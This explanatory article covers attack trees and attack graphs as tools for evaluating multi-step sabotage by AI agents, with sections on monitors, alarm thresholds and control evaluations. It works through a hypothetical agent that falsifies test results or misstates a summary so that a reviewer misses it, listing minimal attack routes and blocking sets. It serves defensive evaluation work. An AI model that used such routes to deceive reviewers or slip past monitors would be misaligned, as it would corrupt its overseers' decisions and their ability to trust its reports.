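# Attack trees and attack graphs for evaluating multi-step sabotage by AI agents

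## What are attack trees and attack graphs, and what would they describe in an AI agent?

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps the attacker must complete. An attack graph is a network that shows how each step makes the next possible. Since the 1990s, computer-security analysts have used both to work out how an intruder could get into a system and where a defence would do the most good. They usually had a human attacker in mind, but the attacker could also be an AI agent, meaning an AI model that uses software tools to do things like read files, run programs and send messages over many steps with little supervision. An agent working against the people running it would probably have to take several actions in sequence to cause serious harm, and most of those actions would look like ordinary work. People testing agents for sabotage need to know which combinations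 of steps lead to harm and which safeguards would interrupt them.

### Misalignment, sabotage and monitoring

Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memo from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describe misalignment as a model's goals, and therefore its behaviour, deviating from what humans intended, whether those humans are developers or users, who do not always want the same thing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted a finer-grained definition in its Risk Report of August 2026, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*. This definition treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. A computation counts as misaligned, even if nobody can observe it, if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood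 it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave).

Sabotage is deliberate action by an AI agent, against its developer's or user's intent, that causes or prepares harm. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a broader definition, which counted altered safety-research results as sabotage whether the model altered them inadvertently or in pursuit of a dangerous goal. The August report excludes honest mistakes, as thezvi notes. The narrower definition fits attack trees better because a tree assumes an attacker with a goal, though a figure that an agent gets wrong by accident has to pass the same reviewer as one it falsifies.

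A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the agent were trying to cause it. Pistillo and Stix recommend such evaluations alongside tests of the model itself, because a model's tendencies are distinct from the strength of the safeguards around it. Earlier work mostly tested the model. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) separately tested four abilities: steering people towards bad decisions, putting bugs into code, hiding capabilities during tests, and undermining oversight. None of these tests covered a full route from a first act to serious harm.

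The monitor is the most important safeguard here. It is a person, program or AI model that reviews an agent's actions and scores how suspicious they are. According to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), AI-based monitors commonly read each of the agent's tool calls, with its arguments and result, and score either the single step or the whole run. Designers can choose the scale. For example, the monitors in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) rated whole runs from 0 (no concerns) to 10 (certain misbehaviour).

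The alarm threshold is the suspicion score above which a monitor stops an action or sends it for review. At a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of harmful actions or tasks that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 harmful tasks and 30 of 1,000 harmless ones has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so a better detection rate usually takes more of the reviewers' time.

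### Why a step is hard to judge on its own

An agent that changes a figure in a results file may be falsifying the result or correcting a typing error, and a monitor that sees only the change has little basis for telling which. *AgentHazard* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate computers, starts from this difficulty, in which steps that each look reasonable can together lead to unauthorised access or destruction.

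*SEAM* (2026), another test for computer-using agents, puts the idea in symbols. Let *I* be the instruction the agent receives and *o*₁ to *o*ₙ the things it observes along the way, such as successive screens. Write harm(·) for whether a careful human reader would judge that going ahead harms the person the agent is working for. Each test case must then satisfy

harm(*I*) = false, harm(*o*ᵢ) = false for every *i*, but harm(*I*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) = true.

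The instruction and each screen are harmless on their own, and only someone who puts them together can see the problem. *SEAM* does not measure sabotage, because its agents are at most careless, but the same formula applies to sabotage if the agent's own actions replace the screens. *SEAM* also pairs every harmful task with a harmless twin, the same workflow with one fact changed so that the action is safe. Without the twin, an agent that refused everything would score perfectly. A monitor also needs to be tested on harmless cases, because one that flags every edit to a results file would catch every falsified figure but be useless for telling them apart from legitimate edits.

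One remedy is to judge the run as a whole, but the verdict may then come too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) instead treats harm as an interval within a run, starting when the agent first commits to anything harmful. In its example, a flag at message 25 or around message 68 deserves credit. A flag at message 1 is far too early and would interrupt legitimate work, and by message 71 the harm is already complete. The benchmark also defines a "decomposition attack", in which a user splits a harmful request into a sequence of smaller ones, none of which could achieve the aim alone. In sabotage, the agent would do the splitting itself, and a monitor could not count on seeing a suspicious request at the start.

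So a monitor or evaluator needs a description of which steps belong together, and an attack tree provides one in advance.

### From fault trees to attack trees

The method comes from safety engineering. A fault tree begins with a failure that engineers want to avoid and works down to the component faults that could cause it, alone or together. By 1981, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had applied a similar method to intruders, in a report on evaluating physical protection systems, *Generic Physical Protection Logic Trees* (Paulus, Olson and Woellhart, 1981). *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of more than 30 related methods, credits Weiss with the first graphical model of attacks on computers. Weiss called the diagrams threat logic trees and presented them in Washington in October 1991 (NIST, *Proceedings of the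 14th National Computer Security Conference*, 1991). The worked example was an intruder seeking administrator privileges on a UNIX system.

It is less clear who coined the term "attack tree". Kordy and colleagues trace it to *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998). But the term may be a little older, because the security writer Bruce Schneier, a co-author of that paper, filed a patent application in December 1996, and the patent's abstract uses it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), an article for programmers, made the term popular.

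In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe. This goal sits at the top of the diagram and is called the root. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these four methods is enough, so the root is an OR gate. Further down, a thief who wants to overhear the combination has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it. Both must happen, so this sub-goal is an AND gate. The analyst keeps dividing sub-goals until the pieces are simple enough to judge directly. These pieces are called leaves, or basic steps.

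The analyst then assigns values to the leaves and works upwards. In the simplest version, each leaf is marked possible or impossible. An OR gate is possible if any of its branches is, and an AND gate only if all of them are. With Schneier's markings, the only possible attacks on the safe are cutting it open and bribing the owner. The analyst can instead give each leaf a cost and use the tree to estimate the effect of countermeasures. In one version of the tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a bribe of $20,000. Paying the person who knows the combination a better salary might raise the price of the bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest such attack would then cost only $60,000, because a threat would be cheaper than the bribe. Leaves can also carry probabilities, but these need more care.

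Schneier argues that a tree is of little use without a description of the attacker. Organised criminals, for example, can afford more expensive attacks than bored graduate students and are more willing to risk prison. Salter and colleagues turn this into a procedure in which the analyst describes the adversary's resources, access and tolerance for risk, then considers countermeasures only for the attacks that fit that description. A description of an AI agent would leave out money and prison and mainly cover which tools and files the agent can reach and what it can do reliably.

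Adam Shostack's textbook chapter *Attack Trees* (2014) recommends trees both for finding threats and for organising threats that analysts have found by other means. The second use is more modest and safer. To build a tree, Schneier advises thinking of every attack one can, handing the result to someone else, and repeating the process, possibly for months. He concedes that one may still have forgotten an attack.

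An attack graph starts from the attacker's present position instead of the final goal. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) compares 70 varieties and illustrates them with a network of three computers, where an intruder has an ordinary user's rights on the first and wants them on the third. In one of the two main types, each node is a state of the entire network and each arrow is an action that changes it. In the other, each node is a single condition, such as "has user rights on the second computer", and the arrows show which conditions make others possible. Attack graphs therefore show the order of steps, which in this example is that the intruder reaches the third computer through the second. A basic attack tree doesn't show order, because an AND gate records only that all its steps must happen at some point.

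### A falsified test result

An attack tree could describe AI sabotage at a company that is deciding whether to release a product. An AI agent runs the tests and writes a summary, and a human reviewer checks the work before the decision. The harm is that a falsified test result reaches the release decision. This example is hypothetical, but the concern is real. Anthropic describes a model that subtly misrepresents research results, and as the misrepresentations compound, the company comes to trust a safeguard that it should not.

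The agent can alter the results, which requires write access, or misstate them in the summary. Either way, the sabotage succeeds only if the reviewer doesn't notice.

| Basic step | Probability (invented) | What an evaluator would examine |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: the agent has write access to the results | 0.5 | the agent's permissions |
| *b*: the agent alters a figure | 0.4 | the agent's behaviour |
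| *c*: the reviewer misses the falsification | 0.2 | the review |
| *d*: the agent misstates the result in the summary | 0.3 | the agent's behaviour |

All four numbers are invented, and nothing about real agents follows from them. Step *a* is strictly a condition and not an action, but it does the same work in the tree. The root is an OR gate over two AND gates:

harm = (*a* AND *b* AND *c*) OR (*c* AND *d*).

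Since *c* stands in both brackets, the expression shortens to *c* AND ((*a* AND *b*) OR *d*).

Each of the four steps can happen or not, which gives sixteen combinations, and five of them produce the harm. Three of those five include a step the agent didn't need. For example, write access adds nothing if the agent misstates the summary and the reviewer misses it. The other two, {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*c*, *d*}, are the minimal attacks, meaning sets of basic steps that achieve the goal but would fail if any step were removed.

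An evaluator can use this list to decide what to test. Every step in the tree belongs to some minimal attack, so none can be ignored, but the steps require different kinds of work. The evaluator can check step *a* by looking up the permissions. Steps *b* and *d* require running the agent and watching what it does, while step *c* requires testing the reviewer, which can be done without the agent. A test can also cover several steps at once. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) counts a case as a failure only when the agent carries out the dangerous behaviour and the assigned monitor misses it, which amounts to an AND gate with two branches. A low failure rate may be due to a well-behaved agent or an effective monitor, and the evaluator can't tell which from the combined rate alone.

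The length of a minimal attack is also somewhat informative. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* finds its evidence more reassuring about harms that need long, highly reliable execution than about one-off actions. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the August 2026 report, similarly takes one of Anthropic's later arguments to be that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough. By that reasoning, {*c*, *d*} deserves attention first, since the agent itself has to do only one thing.

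The same tree also gives the defender a list of blocking sets. A blocking set is a set of basic steps whose prevention stops every attack in the tree, so it must contain at least one step from each minimal attack. Step *c* is in both minimal attacks, so {*c*} is a blocking set by itself. A defender who cannot rely on the reviewer to stop *c* has to prevent *d* and either *a* or *b*, which gives {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *d*}. Preventing only *a* and *b* does not stop the second attack.

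This second list shows where a safeguard would stop every route, but some of its three entries are more attractive than others. {*c*} requires a reviewer who never misses a falsified result. Unless some outside control prevents both acts, {*b*, *d*} depends on the agent's good conduct, which is in doubt. {*a*, *d*} looks better because the company could withdraw write access and have ordinary software copy the result into the summary, and neither measure requires trusting the agent.

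Blocking *c* stops both routes only if *c* is really one step. A reviewer who compares the summary with the results file would catch a misstatement but not an altered file. If missing a misstatement and missing an altered file are separate steps, *c*₁ and *c*₂, the minimal attacks become {*a*, *b*, *c*₁} and {*c*₂, *d*}. They no longer share a step, so no single safeguard stops both routes, and the smallest blocking sets are six pairs. Blocking *c* would also be insufficient if the analyst left out a route that avoids it. For example, if managers sometimes decide before the review is finished, a falsified result can reach them without passing *c*.

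## How is a risk figure computed from an attack tree?

An attack tree can give different risk figures depending on the question. In the falsified-result example, steps *a* to *d* have invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The most likely single attack has a probability of 0.06, and the probability that at least one attack succeeds is 0.088. An analyst who used the standard formula for combining independent routes would get 0.0976, which is wrong because both routes depend on step *c*, the reviewer failing to notice. To avoid such mistakes, an analyst has to know exactly what a tree means and when it is safe to calculate gate by gate.

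### What a tree means

Schneier explained attack trees by example, without formally defining them. Mauw and Oostdijk (2005) gave a formal definition in *Foundations of Attack Trees*. They treat a tree as a description of a collection of attacks and ignore the rest of its layout, because how an analyst groups sub-goals is a modelling choice, not a property of the attacks. Two trees are equivalent if they describe the same collection, so the example tree, (*a* AND *b* AND *c*) OR (*c* AND *d*), is equivalent to its shortened form, *c* AND ((*a* AND *b*) OR *d*).

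Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, define attack trees in a way that is closer to the usual diagrams. A tree consists of a finite set of nodes, a function that assigns each node a type (basic step, OR gate or AND gate) and a function that lists each node's children. The links cannot form a cycle, only the root has no parent, and the basic steps are exactly the nodes without children. A node may have several parents, so many attack trees are directed acyclic graphs rather than trees in the mathematical sense.

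An attack is any set *A* of basic steps, whether or not it achieves anything. The structure function *f*(*v*, *A*) records whether the attack achieves node *v*. It equals 1 in these cases and 0 otherwise:

- *v* is a basic step and belongs to *A*;
- *v* is an OR gate and *f*(*u*, *A*) = 1 for at least one child *u*;
- *v* is an AND gate and *f*(*u*, *A*) = 1 for every child *u*.

An attack succeeds if the function equals 1 at the root. In the example, {*a*, *b*, *d*} fails, and {*a*, *c*, *d*} succeeds but is not minimal.

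Budde and Stoelinga define a tree's meaning as its set of minimal attacks. This loses no information, because in a tree with only AND and OR gates, adding a step to a successful attack can never make it fail. In real sabotage, an extra step may make success less likely. An agent that both alters the file and misstates the summary gives the reviewer two things to notice, which could make *c* less likely, and a basic attack tree cannot express that.

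### One operator for OR, another for AND

To attach numbers to a tree, Mauw and Oostdijk use what they call an attribute domain. This is a set of possible values with two operators, ▽ for OR and △ for AND. The analyst gives every basic step a value, combines the values within each attack using △, and then combines the results across attacks using ▽:

value of the tree = ▽ over all attacks *A* of (△ over all steps in *A*).

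For the most likely attack, △ multiplies and ▽ takes the maximum. For the cheapest attack, △ adds and ▽ takes the minimum. For skill, △ takes the maximum, because an attacker who can manage the hardest step can also manage the easier ones.

For an AI agent, cost might mean the number of tool calls. The tool-call counts and skill levels below are invented, like the probabilities. Steps *a* and *c* score zero on both because the agent does not perform them.

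| Question | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | ▽ (OR) | △ (AND) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How probable is the likeliest attack? | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | max | × | 0.06, from {*c*, *d*} |
| How few tool calls are enough? | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | min | + | 1, from {*c*, *d*} |
| How little skill is enough? | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | min | max | 3, from {*a*, *b*, *c*} |

On these numbers, {*c*, *d*} is more likely and cheaper than {*a*, *b*, *c*}, but a less capable agent, with a skill level of 4, could carry out only {*a*, *b*, *c*}.

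Listing every attack soon becomes impractical. A goal with twenty stages, each of which can be completed in two ways, has 2²⁰ minimal attacks, or just over a million. The leaf-to-root algorithm, which Schneier sketched and Mauw and Oostdijk made precise, avoids listing them. It starts with the values of the basic steps and works upward. Each AND gate uses △ to combine its children's values, and each OR gate uses ▽. The root's value is the answer. In the example, the AND gate over *a*, *b* and *c* yields 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, the AND gate over *c* and *d* yields 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the OR gate at the root takes the larger value, 0.06. For the goal with twenty stages, the algorithm visits only 61 nodes.

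This shortcut is safe only if △ distributes over ▽, that is, if

*x* △ (*y* ▽ *z*) = (*x* △ *y*) ▽ (*x* △ *z*).

The definition compares complete attacks, whereas the algorithm compares fragments of attacks at each OR gate and discards the worse one before the gates above add further steps. The result is still correct if the better fragment stays better whatever steps are added. In the shortened form of the example, the OR gate compares *a* AND *b*, at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, with *d*, at 0.3. It keeps *d*, and multiplying both values by the 0.2 for *c* cannot reverse their order.

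Mauw and Oostdijk give a plausible measure that breaks the rule, the cost of defending against every attack. A defender can stop one attack by preventing its cheapest step, so △ takes the minimum. To stop all attacks, the defender adds up these costs, so ▽ is addition. Suppose that preventing *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* costs 3, 4, 4 and 2. The original tree gives min(3, 4, 4) + min(4, 2) = 5. The shortened tree gives min(4, min(3, 4) + 2) = 4, although it describes the same attacks. The cheapest defence does cost 4, because preventing *c* stops both attacks, but the calculation on the original tree adds a separate cost for each attack. The shortened tree gives the right answer only because it happens to mention *c* once. A reliable method is to find every set of steps whose prevention blocks all attacks and take the cheapest. Here the sets cost 4 for {*c*}, 5 for {*a*, *d*} and 6 for {*b*, *d*}.

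### The likeliest attack and the chance of any attack

A company may care less about the likeliest attack than about the chance that a falsified result gets through by any route. If the steps are independent of one another, this chance is the total probability of all the combinations in which the harm occurs. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, write the sum as

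If each step succeeds independently with its own probability *p*, the probability that at least one attack succeeds is the sum, over every set of steps *A* that completes an attack, of the probability that all the steps in *A* succeed and all the others fail: P(any attack succeeds) = Σ over successful *A* of (∏ *p* for steps in *A*) × (∏ (1 − *p*) for steps not in *A*).

In the example, five of the sixteen combinations succeed. Their probabilities are 0.028 for {*a*, *b*, *c*} alone, 0.018 for {*c*, *d*} alone, 0.018 for {*a*, *c*, *d*}, 0.012 for {*b*, *c*, *d*} and 0.012 for all four steps, which add up to 0.088. The shortened tree gives the same answer with less work, since the reviewer must miss the falsification and at least one of the two ways of falsifying must occur:

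0.2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.088.

Budde and Stoelinga's 2021 formula for this quantity sums over only the minimal attacks. Here that would give 0.028 + 0.018 = 0.046, about half the right answer. An extended version of that work, *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022), sums over all successful attacks instead.

The figure of 0.0976 comes from treating the two routes as independent and calculating 1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.06). Each route's probability already includes the 0.2 for the reviewer's oversight, so the formula treats one review as two separate reviews. It would be correct if the reviewer checked the file and the summary separately and had a 0.2 probability of missing each kind of falsification. Whether *c* is one step or two therefore affects the risk figure as well as the choice of safeguard.

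The error is another failure of distributivity. Combining probabilities at an OR gate by *y* + *z* − *yz* gives *x*(*y* + *z* − *yz*) in the shortened layout, but *xy* + *xz* − *x*²*yz* in the original, where *x*, the probability of the shared step, is squared. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues conclude that no attribute domain can represent the chance of any success, and *Attack tree metrics are operad algebras* (2024) lists it among the measures that did not fit the general frameworks of the time. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's framework does cover it, because each node passes up the probability of every combination of outcomes instead of a single number.

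The choice of measure can decide whether a safeguard appears worthwhile. If the company withdraws write access, so that *a* becomes impossible, the most likely attack still has a probability of 0.06, and the safeguard seems to have achieved nothing. But the chance of any success falls from 0.088 to 0.06. The two measures differ more as minor routes accumulate. With ten routes that share no steps, each with a probability of 0.05, the probability of the most likely attack is still 0.05, while the chance of any success is about 0.40.

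The likeliest-attack figure suits an attacker that commits to one route in advance. The any-success figure suits steps that occur independently, as faults in machine parts roughly do. An agent that checks which steps are open and then picks its route fits neither description well.

The analyst has to decide exactly what question the tree should answer before choosing the operators. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) gives the example "What are the costs of the considered scenario?", which does not specify whose costs to count. Even "What are the costs of the attacker?" leaves open whether the answer should be the minimum, the maximum or the average, and the operator for an OR gate depends on that choice.

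Kordy and colleagues studied attack–defence trees, which include the defender's countermeasures as well as the attacker's steps, and classified the questions asked about them. Many questions, such as what the attacker's minimum cost is, concern one player, and the analyst assumes the worst about the other player's actions. For some questions, the answer for one player determines the answer for the other. For example, if the attacker succeeds with probability *p*, the defender succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. Other questions concern a total across both players, such as the data traffic that an attack and its defence generate together. In the sabotage example, "cost" could mean the agent's tool calls or the reviewer's hours, and these require different leaf values.

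Analysts can agree on the wording and still calculate the risk differently. According to *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), the literature contains several incompatible definitions of what a tree means and of its measures. *ATM* (2023) proposes a formal logic in which analysts can state quantitative questions about a tree exactly. Plain language is often enough if it specifies whatever changes the number. "The risk of sabotage is 6%" could refer to the most likely attack or to any attack, and to one release decision or a year of them. If the company made twenty independent decisions, each with a risk of 0.088, the risk that at least one rested on a falsified result would be about 0.84.

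### Steps that appear more than once

Shared steps can also make the leaf-to-root algorithm give the wrong result for simpler measures such as cost. In an example from Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, an intruder has to pass a turnstile and then a locked door. The intruder can forge a badge for $100 that works at both, or distract the guard at the turnstile for $30 and follow an employee through the door for $80. The algorithm picks the cheaper option at each barrier and adds the costs, which gives $30 + $80 = $110, even though the badge alone would be enough for $100.

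The right figure depends on whether the intruder can use the same badge at both barriers. Mauw and Oostdijk allow a step to occur several times in one attack, so an intruder who uses a badge at both barriers pays for two badges, and the cheapest attack costs $110. Budde and Stoelinga count each step once, which gives $100. An analyst of AI sabotage must also decide whether to count a repeated step once or each time it occurs. Write access, once obtained, may serve many later steps, but if an attack depends on a reviewer missing three falsifications, the reviewer has to fail three times. The diagram should therefore show write access as one shared node and each missed falsification as a separate step.

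If a step is shared, the leaf-to-root algorithm can overstate the cost of an attack, which makes the system look safer than it is. With probabilities, the direction of the error depends on the gate. Suppose two sub-goals, both necessary, each require only write access, which has a probability of 0.5. Treating them as independent at an AND gate gives 0.25, but the correct probability is 0.5. At an OR gate, the same assumption overstates the probability, as the figure of 0.0976 shows. In a large tree with both kinds of gate, an analyst can't assume the errors cancel out.

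For a few measures, the leaf-to-root algorithm still works when branches share a step. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that it gives the right answer when counting a value twice changes nothing and adding steps to an attack can never improve its score. Minimum skill meets both conditions. An attack requires as much skill as its hardest step, so counting a step of skill 3 twice still gives 3, and adding a step can never lower the skill required.

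For other measures, the analyst can try to rewrite the tree so that each step appears only once, as in the shortened form of the example. Some trees do not allow this. For instance, if an attack succeeds whenever any two of three reviewers fail, no formula with only AND and OR gates can express that condition with each reviewer appearing only once.

A more general remedy is a binary decision diagram, which engineers already used for fault trees. It works like a questionnaire that asks about one basic step at a time, always in the same order, and stops as soon as the outcome is certain. In the example, the order could be *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*:

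1. Does *c* happen? If not, the sabotage fails. If so, go to *a*.
2. Does *a* happen? If not, go to *d*. If so, go to *b*.
3. Does *b* happen? If not, go to *d*. If so, the sabotage succeeds.
4. Does *d* happen? If not, the sabotage fails. If so, it succeeds.

The analyst works through four questions instead of sixteen combinations, and no path repeats a step. To find the chance of any success, the analyst works backwards from the end, weighting the chance of success after each answer by the probability of that answer. The chance of success is 0.3 at *d*, 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 at *b*, 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.44 at *a*, and 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.088 at *c*.

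The analyst can also use the same diagram to find the attack most likely to succeed. At each question, the analyst compares the value of continuing without the step with the step's probability times the value of continuing with it, and keeps the larger. This gives 0.3 at *d*, 0.4 at *b*, 0.3 at *a* and 0.06 at *c*. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that this procedure is correct for a wide class of attribute domains, including cost, skill and most likely attack. Their method can also find several of the best attacks, such as the five cheapest, by finding the shortest paths to success in the diagram.

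The calculation time is proportional to the size of the diagram, which can grow exponentially with the number of basic steps. The size depends heavily on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is itself a hard problem. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues report that the diagrams are often small in practice.

Finding a successful attack with the fewest possible steps is provably NP-hard in a tree with shared steps. A fast method for doing so would give a fast method for a huge class of other problems, which most computer scientists think impossible. It is easy to find a minimal attack, meaning one that fails if any step is removed, but that attack may not be the smallest. One can start with all the basic steps and remove them one at a time, putting a step back only if the attack fails without it.

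The proof shows that a fast method for finding smallest attacks could also be used to solve the satisfiability problem quickly, and that problem is NP-hard. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables meets a list of conditions. Each condition names a value for one or more variables and requires at least one of those variables to have its named value. The proof turns the problem into an attack tree with two basic steps for each variable, one for true and one for false. The root is an AND gate that requires at least one of the two steps for every variable and at least one step that satisfies each condition. Every successful attack then has at least *n* steps, and an attack with exactly *n* steps exists only if the satisfiability problem has a solution.

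This limit matters little for hand-drawn trees. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming*, note that test cases in the literature typically have at most 25 nodes, and that any method finds the fastest attack in such trees in under a second. Trees in industry can be far larger, though companies rarely publish them. For a sabotage tree of a few dozen nodes, obtaining credible leaf values will be much harder than computing the result.

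### Steps that must happen in order

In the example, the agent needs write access before it can alter a figure, and it must alter the figure before the review. A sequential AND gate can express this order, unlike an ordinary AND gate, because its children must succeed from left to right, each finishing before the next begins. An attack is then a set of steps and a list of which steps must come before which others. Steps whose order the list does not fix may happen in either order or at the same time.

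Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga point out that sequential AND gates behave exactly like ordinary ones for cost, probability and skill, so an analyst can replace them and use the methods above, provided the leaf values do not depend on the order of the steps. The analyst should also check that the required orders are compatible. If each step can happen only once, an attacker who must complete both "*x*, then *y*" and "*y*, then *x*" cannot succeed, but replacing the sequential gates with ordinary ones would make the attack look possible.

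Order does affect time, which matters to anyone trying to interrupt an attack. Steps under an ordinary AND gate can run in parallel, so the gate takes the maximum of their durations, while a sequential gate adds them up. In an example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, bank robbers break in (1.00 time units), open the safe and escape (0.20). They can cut the safe open in 0.67 units, for a total of 1.87, or look for the key (0.50) and the combination (1.00) at the same time, for a total of 2.20. The fastest attack therefore takes 1.87 units.

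The leaf-to-root algorithm handles this case correctly because no step is shared. It can fail when a tree has both a fixed order and shared steps. Suppose that *x*, *y* and *z* take 2, 3 and 4 hours, and that the attacker must complete both "*x*, then *y*" and "*y*, then *z*". The algorithm computes 5 hours for the first pair and 7 for the second, then returns 7, as if the pairs could run in parallel. But *y* is the same step in both pairs, so the three steps must run in sequence, which takes 9 hours. Ordinary decision diagrams do not solve this problem because they contain no information about order.

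When a tree has both shared steps and sequential gates, adding a step to a successful attack can also make it fail. If both children of a sequential gate contain the same optional step, an attacker who performs it can no longer finish the first child before starting the second. The minimal attacks therefore no longer describe the tree completely.

Budde and Stoelinga left the analysis of such trees as an open problem in 2021. Later that year, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga solved it for the fastest attack. Their method gives every node a completion time, turns each gate into constraints on those times, and uses standard optimisation software to find the earliest possible time for the root. It solved all 2,400 artificial trees they tested, which had up to 262 nodes, and took about 19 seconds on the slowest. Generating candidate attacks one by one failed on nearly 4% of the trees with up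 to 160 nodes, even with a limit of 10,000 seconds per tree.

No efficient method seems to cover every measure yet. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2022, and Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg expect their 2025 framework to extend to ordered trees but have not worked this out. The gap matters little for a sabotage analysis that needs only probabilities. An analyst who wants to know how quickly an agent could complete an attack can use the 2021 method.

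### Several quantities at once

The cheapest attack may do little damage, so an analyst can compute a Pareto front instead of combining cost and damage into one score. The front is the set of attacks that no other attack beats on one measure without being worse on another. Budde and Stoelinga give an example with three attacks, measured by time and cost. The first takes 2 units of time and costs 3, the second takes 1 and costs 3, and the third takes 2 and costs 1. The first is not on the front, because each of the others matches it on one measure and beats it on the other. The second and third are both on the front, since the second is faster and the third is cheaper.

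Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that the leaf-to-root algorithm can compute a Pareto front if each node passes up a set of value pairs instead of one value. An OR gate merges the sets it receives, an AND gate combines every pair from one set with every pair from the other, and both then delete any pair that another pair beats. A similar method works for leaf values that the analyst knows only as ranges, carrying the lowest and highest possible values up the tree together. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) applies Pareto fronts to trees where the defender's measures also have costs, so the defender can see how much each increase in spending would raise the attacker's costs.

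When attacks are also compared by damage, a calculation that starts from the list of minimal attacks can leave out some that belong on the front. Suppose that an altered results file does 6 units of damage, because other people will rely on it later, and a misstated summary does 2. With the tool calls from the table, {*c*, *d*} takes 1 call and does 2 units of damage, while {*a*, *b*, *c*} takes 4 calls and does 6. An agent that does both needs 5 calls and causes 8 units of damage. All three attacks belong on the front, but the last one, {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}, is not minimal.

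## What does an attack graph add, and how has it been applied to AI agents?

An attack tree ends at a single harm. The tree for the falsified test result stops at the release decision, but the altered results file remains and can mislead whoever uses it next. To cover that later harm, an analyst would have to draw a second tree that repeats the steps for getting write access and altering a figure. An attack graph can include both harms because it records the situation after each action, and any number of later actions can start from that situation.

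### What a tree leaves out

In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler objected that fault trees cannot model repeated attempts, timing, access controls or loops. In their example of a loop, an intruder starts at one machine, moves through two others and returns to the first with more privileges. A tree has no good way to distinguish the second visit from the first.

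Each node in their graph is a stage of an attack, defined by the machines the intruder has reached, the intruder's level of access there and any changes the intruder has made so far. The edges, or arrows, are actions. An action appears only at stages that meet its conditions, so the graph shows which later actions each new privilege makes possible.

For the falsified result, a stage could record whether the agent has write access, whether the file is false, whether the summary is false, and whether the review is over. The tree has one step, *b*, for altering a figure, but the graph has separate edges for altering it before and after the review, so the analyst can give them different probabilities.

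Phillips and Swiler let each edge carry a probability of success, a time or a level of effort. If an edge with probability *p* is given the length −ln *p*, adding lengths along a path is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path is the most likely attack. In the example, {*c*, *d*} has a length of 1.61 + 1.20 = 2.81 and {*a*, *b*, *c*} has a length of 0.69 + 0.92 + 1.61 = 3.22, so {*c*, *d*} is again more likely. Standard algorithms find the shortest path very quickly, even on large graphs. A step that serves two sub-goals needs to occur only once on a path, which avoids the double counting that can mislead the leaf-to-root algorithm. However, Phillips and Swiler doubted that the weights would ever be accurate enough to single out one path, and recommended computing every path that is nearly as short as the shortest.

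### From network states to logical rules

Phillips and Swiler wanted a program to build the graph from templates of known attacks, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker. The program could work backwards from a goal, adding every action that might lead to it, or forwards from a starting point to find everything an intruder could reach. Because it would join fragments of known attacks wherever they fit, it could find sequences that nobody had written down. Phillips and Swiler had not yet built a graph of realistic size.

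*Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004) describes a working toolkit based on model checking, a technique that explores the states a system can reach and looks for violations of a stated property, such as that an intruder never gains administrator rights on the database machine. An ordinary model checker stops at the first violation, but the one in this toolkit returns every sequence of actions that ends in a violation. These sequences make up the attack graph.

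Each action in the model has preconditions and effects. For example, an action may require user rights on one machine and a connection to a second, and give the intruder administrator rights on the second. In one small network, the full graph had 362 states. Removing one action available to the intruder cut it to 213, and removing another cut it to 66. The toolkit also found a single action whose removal would stop every attack. Finding the smallest set of actions whose removal stops every attack is NP-complete in general, so the toolkit computes an approximation. The graphs, which Sheyner and Wing call exhaustive, cover only the actions and connections that someone has put into the model.

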